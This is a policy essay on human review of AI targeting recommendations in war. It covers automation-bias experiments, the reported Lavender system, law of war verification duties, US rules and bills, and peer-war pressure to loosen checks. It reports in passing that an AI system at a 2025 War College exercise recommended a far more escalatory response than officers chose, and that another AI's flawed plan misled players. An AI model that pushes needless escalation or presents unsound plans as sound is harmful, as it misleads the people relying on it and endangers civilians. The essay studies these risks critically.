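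Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*. More than 500 people saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it was an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their answer about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

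That result is worrying, although the participants could not look at the evidence again. They had to rely on a fading memory, and someone who is unsure has reason to listen to advice. The experiment is a good model of an officer who has glimpsed a video and then has to accept or reject the machine's label, but not of one who can replay the video and ask for another image.

Experience with AI affects how people use its advice, but a little experience may not help. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the algorithm slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore lead officers to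 trust AI more without helping them judge when to trust it. The participants were members of the public, so armies would need to test this on their own staff.

Reviewers catch some errors. In the drone experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, people who had to confirm the software's labels removed about a quarter of its errors, after subtracting any they added. That is close to the 20% row of the earlier break-even table, the row least favourable to review.

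Better software may make the remaining errors harder to catch because they are rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for tools in crowded images, much as airport screeners search baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. An officer who has approved 99 correct nominations may be just as likely to miss an error in the hundredth. Airports insert false images of weapons to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. A headquarters could likewise insert known errors into the queue if it could reliably remove them before anyone fired.

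### What the Lavender checks could have found

If the reports about Lavender are accurate, the Israeli army knew roughly how often its software was wrong and accepted the errors. Abraham's sources said that intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked and found it about 90% accurate at identifying Hamas members. The army then approved the system for general use about two weeks into the war. At its peak, the system reportedly marked 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 of them were not members.

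A sample of that size can measure a rate to within a few percentage points, but the rate depends on what the checkers counted as a correct match. If they included people with loose ties to Hamas, the share whom an army could lawfully attack would be lower than the share they counted as correct. The sources said the system sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

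The reported check of about 20 seconds could have found few of these errors. According to the sources, officers mainly confirmed that the target was a man, since women do not serve in the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. That would catch the error if a militant's sister now used his phone, but not if his brother did. It would also miss a male police officer flagged because of his friends, however careful the reviewer was.

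The Israeli military disputes this account. It called the published figures baseless, and it told The Guardian in 2024 that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions and the army's own rules. These checks could catch many of the errors that Abraham's sources described, but the army has published no records of how long its analysts took or how many people they rejected as targets.

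Lack of time was probably not the obstacle. Spending twenty minutes on each of 37,000 people would take about 12,300 hours, which about 51 people could complete in a month of daily eight-hour shifts. Twenty minutes may be too short to establish that someone belongs to an armed group, but it is long enough to find out who has been using a phone if the recordings are available.

### Which errors a reviewer can catch

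Witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reports. The experiments support that warning when the approver has only the machine's answer. With better evidence, reviewers can easily catch some errors but will miss others no matter how many reviews they do.

| Error | What would reveal it | Chance that a reviewer catches it |
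|---|---|---|
| A bus labelled as a launcher in a clear picture | The picture itself | Good, even in a few seconds |
| A former base that is now a school | A recent image or a public map | Good with new evidence, poor with the old folder |
| A well-made decoy | A different kind of sensor, or watching over time | Poor from the same video |
| A civilian whose contacts resemble a militant's | Independent evidence about that person | Very poor in a short check |
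| Civilians who arrive after the last image | A live view just before the strike | Good only if a sensor is watching |
| A launcher the software missed | A separate search of the raw imagery | None, because it never reaches the reviewer |

The ratings are judgements drawn from the cases above, since nobody has published tests of how well reviewers catch each kind of error. The most important factor is whether the reviewer has evidence unaffected by the machine's mistake. Extra time helps if the reviewer uses it to get such evidence.

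The bombing of the Chinese embassy involved no AI, but the reviewers of that target also lacked independent evidence. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress in July 1999 that officers had used an unsuitable method to locate the arms agency from its street address. Several government databases should have exposed the mistake, but they all still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. The reviewers who consulted them found nothing wrong, and each additional database made the location seem more certain.

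One intelligence officer doubted the location and told colleagues before the Belgrade strike, but the doubts did not reach anyone who stopped it. In the Minab case, too, someone had noticed that something was wrong. Neither system required the people approving the strike to resolve such doubts first.

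## What the law fixes and what commanders may vary

For doubts like those about Belgrade and Minab, the law of war requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. That duty applies in every armed conflict, and no government can suspend it to speed up its strikes. Governments also set their own limits, such as the number of expected civilian deaths at which a decision goes to a minister, and they can tighten or loosen these from one war to the next. A commander in a hurry may therefore ask to drop a safeguard that rests only on policy, but not one that the law requires.

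### Which states the treaty binds

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on wars between states. About 175 states have joined it, including Britain, most other NATO members, Russia, Ukraine and China. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The treaty therefore binds both sides in Ukraine but none of the three main combatants in the 2026 war on Iran. It would not govern fighting between the United States and China either, unless the US government agreed to apply it.

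States outside the treaty must still obey customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe they are legally required to. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded that the main duties on choosing and attacking targets are customary, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. The United States disputes some of the details but accepts that it must distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid excessive harm and take precautions. Lawyers disagree about which type of war is being fought in Gaza, but these duties apply to both.

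The rule on doubt is less settled as customary law. Until July 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual stated that the law did not presume people to be civilians. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

### The duties on each attack

Distinction means attacking only fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The imaginary fuel store met both conditions while it supplied the missile force. Once a heating company took it over, it probably met neither, even though the tanks and fence looked the same.

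If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat them as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for places that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools. Neither article sets a percentage for how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops.

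This makes the rule hard to apply to software that scores people. Andersin (2025) explains in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* that a facial recognition system returns only a probability, never a definite yes or no. Raising the score required for a match reduces false matches but misses more of the people the system is looking for. An army can set that score to suit its needs, but doubt remains about a particular man who scores just above it. If a list is 90% accurate, as Abraham's sources said of Lavender, an officer who knows only that a man is on it faces a one-in-ten chance that the listing is wrong. Lawyers could dispute whether that doubt is substantial. If a few minutes with the phone records could resolve it, they would have less to dispute, because the duty to verify would apply whatever the size of the doubt.

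Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so the actual number of civilian deaths does not determine whether a strike was lawful. There is no fixed ratio of civilian harm to military advantage, and two expected civilian deaths might be excessive for one supply lorry but acceptable for a launcher about to fire on a city.

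Article 57 also requires attackers to take precautions. They must verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. AI target generation could make that last duty more demanding by giving commanders more targets to choose from. If software finds five bridges on a supply route, for example, the staff may have to explain why it bombed the one beside a market.

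No article of the Protocol requires a person to approve each strike. The duties fall on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, whatever their rank. That could include an officer who sets the score above which people become targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that these duties presuppose someone with the training, information, time and procedures to exercise real judgement. If so, a person who clicks "approve" without any of these does not help the attacker comply with the law.

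### What makes a check feasible

Britain's 1998 declaration defines "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The United States uses a similar definition. In practice, what is feasible depends mainly on time, danger and the means available.

A force has time to collect new images and search public maps before striking a fuel store, but may have time only for a second look at the live video before striking a launcher. The law does not expect an aircrew to risk flying low over working air defences just to get a better view, but a force that can send a cheap drone instead has less reason not to check. The law requires an army to make reasonable use of the sensors it has, but not to use sensors it does not own.

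The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal called the duty to verify "high but not absolute". It said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and must direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. Part of the duty therefore arises before any target appears, so a commander who never arranged for anyone to update the files cannot answer every criticism by saying they were old.

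The same article can therefore require days of work on one target and seconds on another. Intense fighting reduces the amount of checking needed to meet the legal standard but does not change the standard itself.

### Whether the saved time has to go into checking

Software that frees staff gives a commander more people who could check targets. If it releases 30 analysts from gathering data, and each works eight hours a day, together they could check 720 nominations a day, spending 20 minutes on each. Before the software, the commander could have said that nobody was available to do this, but that is no longer true.

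Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that technology can raise the standard for judging an attacker when it makes more precautions feasible. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that if a force chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves little time for verification, it should not be able to use the lack of time as an excuse.

A commander might reply that the 30 analysts are busy finding more targets, and that the definition of "feasible" includes military considerations. This reply is stronger when the enemy's actions dictate how fast the force must work. If missiles are landing on a city, an analyst's time may be better spent finding the next launcher than taking a second look at a tank in an open field. The reply is much weaker for buildings that nobody needs to strike today. The legal duties apply to each attack, so a force that nominates 1,000 buildings a day but can properly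 check only 400 can choose to strike only those 400. No international court seems to have ruled on this argument in a case about AI, but it follows closely from the wording of the treaty.

Much faster civilian-protection checks might now be feasible. According to Shoker and Dorsey, a Pentagon report says that the department's civilian protection centre developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant, which reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise. If the tool performs that well in war, a force that has it could rarely claim that it had no time to use it.

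Nobody outside the department has confirmed the figure, and an exercise area is probably easier to map than a city at war. Shoker and Dorsey also point out that saving time does not make the information more accurate.

Human Rights Watch goes further and calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states meet certain conditions, including meaningful human control. The duty of feasible precautions does not by itself require a moratorium. It supports delaying or refusing strikes that a force cannot check, but it could also oblige a force to use software that detects civilians better than its staff can.

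### Limits that governments set for themselves

Rules of engagement may be stricter than the law but not looser. Governments tighten them to keep allies, protect relations with a host country or avoid helping the enemy recruit. American policy on strikes against terrorist suspects outside recognised war zones shows how much such limits can vary while the law stays the same.

| Policy | Certainty that the target is present | Certainty that civilians will be unharmed |
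|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| Trump, 2017 | Reasonable certainty | Near certainty, with reported exceptions for adult men |
| Biden, 2022 | Near certainty | Near certainty |

In February 2025 CBS News reported that the second Trump administration had loosened the limits again and given commanders more freedom to order strikes. The full rules are not public.

Neither "near" nor "reasonable" certainty has an official percentage. In practice, near certainty requires an officer to gather more evidence, which for a suspect in a house could mean days of watching instead of hours. Near certainty that civilians will be unharmed is also much stricter than proportionality, which permits some expected civilian deaths if the military advantage is large enough. These policies did not cover ordinary battles, where American rules of engagement have typically required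 "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a legitimate military target.

Casualty thresholds, by contrast, govern who has to approve a strike. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that the commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. This could mean that the staff withheld proposals he would have refused, or that his review was a formality.

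The threshold also determines how many nominations go to the most senior approver. In a hypothetical example, a force has 300 nominations a day, of which 60 carry some expected civilian deaths and six carry more than 30. If a minister spends ten minutes on each nomination above the threshold, a threshold of zero would take ten hours a day and a threshold of 30 would take one. With the lower threshold, the force would need more people with authority to decide, or nominations would queue.

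Israel raised its limits on civilian deaths after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. According to a December 2024 investigation by The New York Times, an order issued that day let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. Earlier limits had often been zero and rarely reached ten. Abraham's sources described a similar allowance of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender marked. The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law.

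A threshold is dangerous when officers treat it as an allowance. Twenty expected deaths may be within the limit but still excessive for a strike on a junior fighter, and the officer has to make that judgement for each strike. Thresholds also depend on the staff's estimate. If software counts 18 people in a building that holds 40, the case never reaches the senior officer who should have reviewed it.

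Governments also set target engagement authority by policy. The law does not specify a rank, so a government may reserve a decision for a minister or delegate it to a captain, as long as whoever decides has enough information and competence to carry out the legal duties.

### The American civilian harm plan and its cuts

After the mistaken Kabul drone strike of 2021 and press investigations into earlier air wars, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin issued the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. It created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, put specialists in the major commands, and set out to improve how the military investigated civilian harm and learned from it. Teams were to study the "civilian environment", meaning where people live and what they depend on, before planners chose targets. The plan also called for measures to avoid misidentifying targets,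 including ways to challenge a staff's assumptions. In December 2023 the Defense Department turned much of the plan into a standing instruction.

The department said that the plan would apply both to counterterrorism and to large wars against peer adversaries, where one headquarters might have to consider hundreds of strikes a day. Much of the work suits such a war, because specialists can map hospitals, water plants and refugee routes before it starts.

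Under Hegseth, the department cut these offices. Shoker and Dorsey report that the centre went from roughly 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and that the department also cut or reorganised civilian harm staff elsewhere. During the war on Iran, Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers. The cuts do not change any legal duty, but they leave fewer people to compile the information that commanders need to meet it. Because these specialists did most of their work in advance, removing them probably saved very little time in approving strikes.

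Some members of Congress want to rebuild this capacity. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would create a civilian harm office within the defense secretary's staff, responsible for bringing civilian protection into planning and targeting.

### American rules and bills on human approval

The main American policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target. The directive largely does not cover decision support software such as Maven. American officers approve strikes on Maven's nominations because doctrine and rules of engagement give them that authority.

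The directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an updated directive and annual reviews of key guidance, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that the Pentagon had 90 days to review and update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, and no replacement appears to be public. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego 2026).

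The administration has also tried to stop suppliers from setting their own limits. Hegseth's January policy requires AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated. Even if the Pentagon had accepted these safeguards, the one on weapons would have barely affected software that only recommends targets to an officer.

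The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require the Pentagon to write policy for AI used in "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", covering testing, training, records and ways for operators to intervene. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said that conventional planning has checks built in because many people with different expertise take part, whereas nobody can easily follow how an AI system reached its plan. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight in the same article but worried that the restrictions would not loosen quickly enough as the software improved.

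The House text leaves most of the content to the Pentagon, which would have a year after enactment to write "appropriate" requirements and "combat-effective" arrangements for intervention. The text does not require a person to approve each nomination.

The Senate committee's version is more specific. Liang reports that it would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection and to let people supervise them, intervene, or shut them down. Pentagon testers would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the Senate language, part of which came from Kelly, would prevent humans from being removed entirely from the kill chain. But giving a person only a veto might satisfy that requirement, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI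 Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not describe what human judgement would look like.

The proposed incident database may be the most useful part. Under Kelly's original bill, it would include cases in which AI chose a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked the target. If units reported these cases honestly, the Pentagon would learn how many errors reviewers catch. Outsiders cannot now estimate that number for any system in use.

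Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill and the Senate committee had approved its own. Neither bill was law at the start of December.

### One strike under two policies

In a hypothetical case, software labels a vehicle beside a village workshop as a missile launcher. An analyst who hasn't seen the software's score recognises the launch tubes in the live video. The staff expects one bomb on the nearest aircraft to kill six civilians in the workshop. A smaller bomb on the same aircraft would also destroy the launcher and probably kill two. Launchers of this type stay in place for half an hour on average.

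The legal analysis does not depend on the government's policy. The launcher is a military objective, and the video leaves no serious doubt about what it is. The crew has to use the smaller bomb, since it is available and powerful enough. The commander must then decide whether two expected deaths are excessive. If the launcher is likely to fire at a city, most military lawyers would probably accept that the deaths are not excessive.

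Under a strict policy, the defence minister must decide on any strike expected to kill a civilian, which takes 40 minutes. By the earlier dwell-time formula, the launcher has a 26% chance of still being there after that delay. A looser policy lets a colonel approve strikes with up to ten expected civilian deaths. The colonel decides in five minutes, when the launcher has an 85% chance of still being there. Both policies are lawful, but under the strict one the launcher will usually have left before the minister decides.

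If nobody has seen the far side of the workshop and a drone already overhead could film it in two minutes, the law probably requires the extra look, even though the looser policy does not. Filming would lower the chance of catching the launcher only slightly, from 85% to 79%, and would show whether more people are there. A colonel who skips it could therefore obey the rules of engagement and still break the law. If the launcher's crew were already raising a missile to fire, waiting two minutes might not be feasible.

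If the drone films 30 people sheltering behind the wall, the colonel has to pass the case to a general, because the expected deaths now exceed ten. The general can waive the colonel's limit but cannot approve the strike if the harm would be excessive. If the new angle shows that the launch tubes are irrigation pipes, no commander, whatever their rank, may approve the strike.

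## Whether the checks should bind less in war against a peer

A government may lawfully let a colonel approve strikes that it once reserved for a minister. Many officers think it should do so in a peer war, a high-intensity war against a state of comparable military strength. They fear that armies will keep following the rules they made for counterinsurgency, in which they fought irregular forces living among civilians, usually at a low tempo and with control of the air.

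### The command rheostat

Hart proposes a "command rheostat" for approval, named after the dial that varies an electric current. In a confrontation short of war, leaders would keep tight control, because every action sends a political signal. In a full-scale war, the force would attack enemy artillery and missile systems faster than a person could decide, but leaders would still tightly control strikes on strategic targets that might provoke a nuclear response. The targeting system would have to support both highly centralised human decisions and "complete autonomy".

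Hart works at Oracle and has a commercial interest in the cloud computing he recommends, so his view of how much automation a war needs deserves some caution. His point about authority does not depend on buying anything, and he notes that controls already varied in Libya, Iraq and Syria. But he does not explain what evidence would justify changing the controls, or who would reverse the change afterwards.

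Lawyers in the US Army reached a similar position by different reasoning. Modirzadeh (2025), in *Violent, Vicious, and Fast*, identifies "The Eighteenth Gap" as their most influential text. Lieutenant General Charles Pede, then the Army's most senior lawyer, and Colonel Peter Hayden published the article in 2021. An Army study had listed 17 gaps in its readiness for conventional war after years of counterinsurgency. Pede and Hayden added an eighteenth, between what the law of war requires and what commanders, soldiers and the public had come to expect. They wrote that some commanders in training exercises paused to consider who had authority to release a 500-pound bomb, and that the enemy formation then either escaped or destroyed the American one.

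Those commanders paused because they were unsure whether they had the authority to release the bomb. If they had known beforehand that they did, they would have had no reason to pause. The exercises are good evidence for settling authority before a battle, but they do not show that anyone spent too long checking what the bomb would hit.

Pede described a 2014 attack in the Donbas in an earlier speech, which appears in Duke University's *LTG Pede on the COIN/CT “hangover”; ROE, war-sustaining targets, and much more!* (2020). A drone hovered over two Ukrainian battalions for 30 seconds before Russian artillery opened fire. The Ukrainian commanders hesitated to shoot back because their superiors had warned them not to be provocative. Within three minutes the Russians had destroyed both battalions, killing 23 people and wounding 93.

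Here too, the obstacle was a political instruction. Guns that are shelling a battalion need little further identification. If the attack really lasted only three minutes, even instant permission would have left the Ukrainians little time to locate the guns, aim and land their own shells. The case supports giving units under fire standing permission to return it, but it has little bearing on how long a staff should spend reviewing a nominated target that isn't firing.

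### More targets than a minister can consider

The best-known estimate of the number of targets in a peer war comes from David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general and the main planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. In *Airpower, Law and the Warfighter's Perspective*, Deptula (2023) expects 100,000 or more aimpoints in a war with China around Taiwan, compared with about 40,000 in 1991. He adds that the 1991 campaign took 43 days, while a planner in the war against Islamic State told him that vetting a single target or getting it approved often took 45 to 50 days. He concludes that the scale of a war with China would make the planning and collateral damage work of the past 20 years impossible.

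A 50-day procedure would be useless in such a war, but much shorter checks would still be possible. Spending ten minutes on each of the 100,000 aimpoints would take about 16,700 hours. Over a 43-day campaign, that is roughly 390 hours a day, which 49 people could cover in eight-hour shifts. The reviews might take less time than that, because an aimpoint is only one spot for a weapon to hit, and reviewers could consider the dozens on a single airbase together. Deptula does not give a duration for the war or explain how he arrived at the 100,000 figure, so it is best treated as an experienced planner's guess.

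Deptula's own campaign shows that an approval process can be fast. He had a lawyer in his planning cell and no approval board above him. After American aircraft bombed the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, killing hundreds of civilians sheltering there, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, began taking part in approving targets in the city. If a check had prevented that strike, later approvals might have stayed faster.

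Some of the work that becomes urgent in a war against a peer is not part of approving targets. According to Defense Daily, Steven Wert, who ran the US Air Force's digital programmes, said a high-end war in the Pacific would require automation to maintain "target custody", which means keeping continuous track of each target. Software that did this well would give approvers more time, because a launcher that had driven off could still be found.

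The number of targets is a much stronger argument against having ministers approve individual strikes. In counter-terrorism, Tollast and colleagues write, a force might carry out one planned operation every few weeks and several dynamic strikes a day. Ministers and civil servants got used to following the sensitive ones closely. In a war with 300 strikes a day, a minister who spent ten minutes on each would need 50 hours a day.

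Tollast and colleagues therefore expect authority for most strikes, especially against targets of opportunity, to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders. They acknowledge that some of those commanders will cause serious civilian harm or provoke the enemy to escalate, and that ministers will answer for decisions they did not make. One British official told them that social media now show the damage from a strike instantly, so ministers face immediate demands to account for it. Ministers may then tolerate less risk just when the fighting requires more delegation.

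Commanders can pass a decision down the ranks and still keep the check. A brigade officer may know better than a minister whether a village is empty. But junior commanders often have less to check with. Major Jason Young, whom Modirzadeh quotes, points out that tactical commanders control few, if any, high-quality sensors and lack the people and time to test their assumptions at length. Young uses this to argue against demanding too much of them, but it is also a reason to restrict the kinds of target they may approve.

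Commanders may also have to decide without a lawyer. JINSA describes frontline leaders "from colonel to corporal" as playing an increasingly decisive part in applying the law of war. Colonel Ryan Dowdy, a senior US Army lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Multi-Domain Operations* (2024) that headquarters will have to disperse to survive, so a commander's lawyer may be somewhere else. He considers having a lawyer present good practice but not a legal requirement, and wants commanders to learn the rules thoroughly before a war.

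The most useful suggestion from Tollast and colleagues is that ministers who are unwilling to delegate freely should at least define the limits more precisely. For example, an order might let a colonel approve strikes on artillery anywhere outside a town but require a general's approval to strike any bridge that carries civilian traffic. Ministers would need some days to write such an order, but they could do it in peacetime, so writing it would not delay any strike.

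### When the enemy cuts the link

In Iraq and Afghanistan, Western forces could usually rely on their radios and satellites. Hart expects a peer enemy to jam communications and destroy headquarters. He imagines a Swedish corvette, a Norwegian F-35 and Finnish troops in the Baltic that have lost contact with NATO command but can still share data with one another. If every strike needed permission from above, the enemy could stop all three from attacking by jamming their link to command. Adding reviewers at headquarters would not help units that cannot reach them, so this scenario is one of the best arguments for giving units some authority in advance.

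The broken link also stops information from coming in. A unit out of contact for six hours may not know that refugees have started using a road or that allied troops have taken a hill. It can still judge a gun it sees firing, but it has less reason to trust a six-hour-old report about a warehouse. Its authority should therefore cover targets its own sensors can confirm, and its authority over targets that depend on other people's reports should expire as those reports age.

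A commander should not gain wider powers just by losing contact. Hart notes that units may disconnect deliberately, and they would have another reason to do so if losing contact freed them from the checks.

### Easy to recognise and easy to fake

A tank is harder to mistake for a civilian than an insurgent is. Much of a modern army's equipment also gives off signals that reveal its position. Tollast and colleagues report that in Ukraine, signals intelligence has been critical for finding moving targets quickly, because satellite images arrive too late. Radars that track shells can locate scores of enemy guns. More accurate target nominations weaken the case for review, so war against a peer justifies less checking of a target's identity.

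The argument for loosening the checks is weaker in cities. In his speech at Duke University, Pede predicted that peer enemies would deliberately use cities for defence on a large scale, and cited Stalingrad and Berlin. Ground radar can pick up vehicles and people on foot dozens of kilometres away, but Tollast and colleagues say staff would still need to identify them visually. They think this may be little trouble on the open land of eastern Ukraine but a serious obstacle in more populated areas. They add that British and French plans to strike deep behind the front would almost inevitably bring attacks close to infrastructure that civilians also use.

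Some American officers expect to know very little about such places. In a 2025 article quoted by Modirzadeh, Milford Beagle, Joseph Berger and Jack Einhorn warn that in a fast peer war "we may only know the size of the building and nothing more". They also predict that there will be no explicit rule requiring higher-level approval for strikes likely to injure a certain number of people. That combination is hard to defend, because if the staff knows only the size of a building, its casualty estimate is barely more than a guess, and a second opinion is worth more than usual.

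Peer enemies are also better at deception. Deptula lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the reasons the old methods will fail. He is probably right that they will make careful work harder, but they also make it more necessary. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy guns and misleading movements drew the opposing side's strikes, and that side lost about half its force. He acknowledges that the details are limited, but if an enemy puts out one convincing decoy for every real launcher, half the nominations will be wrong. An army short of missiles will then want to check each one with a second kind of sensor.

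The people in a hurry may also be easy to fool. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team planning operations in the Pacific asked an AI system for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. When the players discovered this half an hour later, one of them still answered, "The machine said it was okay." This is only one anecdote, the system ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, and the team was planning a campaign rather than approving targets. Better models would make fewer such mistakes, but their users would not necessarily be more willing to question a plan.

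### What defeat would cost

Deptula argues that losing to insurgents is serious but usually local and recoverable, whereas losing to China could change the global balance of power. Pede said at Duke University that hesitation in a peer war could bring "existential failure", rather than just a missed target whom the force will catch later. If the stakes are that high, a valid strike is worth more, so a force should be more willing to accept mistakes to avoid missing valid targets.

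The average target can matter less in a war with higher stakes. Suppose defeat would be 100 times as bad as in a counterinsurgency, but the force has to strike 1,000 times as many targets to avoid it. The average target then matters a tenth as much. A few targets would matter far more, such as a ship carrying invasion troops across the Taiwan Strait, and a commander might reasonably accept more risk to hit one. But the danger of losing the war is a poor reason to rush a strike on one of hundreds of supply depots, particularly when missiles are scarce.

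A peer war could bring nuclear catastrophe as well as defeat. China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so a conventional strike could lead to a nuclear one. Suppose a nuclear exchange would do a million times as much harm as an ordinary strike does good. A strike with a one in 10,000 chance of provoking an exchange would then have an expected harm 100 times as large as the benefit of an ordinary strike. Nobody knows the real numbers, but this risk rarely arises in counterinsurgency, and for some targets it makes the case for careful approval stronger in a peer war.

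Hart accepts this, since he would keep tight control of targets near a nuclear threshold. Talbert would also relax some safeguards for missile defence but keep deliberate or strategic strikes slow. US nuclear policy already has one rule of this sort. According to DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, it prohibits executive agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The rule applies in any kind of war, but it does not cover a conventional attack on an enemy's nuclear command post, where a government might want similar protection.

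In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that warns of nuclear missile attack. American officials told the Washington Post they were concerned. Russia's nuclear doctrine at the time listed attacks that would undermine its nuclear response as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. Russia did not use them, which is mildly reassuring, but that would also have been the most likely outcome if the chance of a nuclear response had been one in 100.

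Software may also be biased towards escalation. In another War College exercise in July 2025, according to Wilcox and Metcalf, officers had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack, and they settled on one far less aggressive than the AI system's first recommendation. The exercise could not establish which response was better, but it shows that a staff that simply accepted the first recommendation would have responded far more aggressively to a nuclear power.

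### Rules that outlast the war

Pede calls the effect of counterinsurgency on American officers a "hangover". They spent 19 years under strict rules and kept the habits afterwards. If he is right about how habits form, an army that spent three years under loose rules could keep its loose habits too, and take them into a war where they would do much more harm than good.

There are early signs of this, even without a peer war. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Dowdy reports that some leaders are now "overcorrecting" and confusing looser policies with a looser reading of the law, though he does not say how many. He is an Army officer who supports closing the gap that Pede and Hayden described, so his warning is hard to dismiss as an outsider's complaint.

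Modirzadeh argues more broadly that the Army's lawyers do not reject the law of war but are narrowing how the military interprets it, in favour of speed and commanders' discretion and against outside scrutiny. The lawyers would answer that they are only separating law from policy, and that soldiers need to know the difference. That answer is partly right, because a commander who wrongly believes that any civilian death is illegal may fail to defend her own troops. But policy limits also had practical benefits, such as preserving the support of allies, and a government that removes the limits because the law does not require them may still need those benefits.

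Two of the same lawyers, whom Modirzadeh quotes, recognise part of this problem. They think the public wrongly sees Israel as indifferent to civilian suffering, and that this perception has contributed to a sense of strategic failure. Even if they are right about the law, correcting the public's understanding of it might not win back the lost support.

A government can limit the damage by giving looser rules an end date. If a wartime order lapsed after 30 days unless a minister renewed it in writing, officials would have to defend it repeatedly rather than remember to repeal it. Renewal can become a formality, just as approving a class of target can, so the minister would also need to see what the previous month's strikes had hit.

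### Whether counterinsurgency allows more checking

Pede says forces in Iraq and Afghanistan usually kept a target under surveillance for hours, watching from a secure base, to confirm that the enemy was there and learn the local pattern of life. No enemy fighter aircraft threatened the drones. Deptula warns that the airspace over the Taiwan Strait will be contested and that there will be no continuous video. Counterinsurgency therefore allowed more checking of a building than a peer war probably would.

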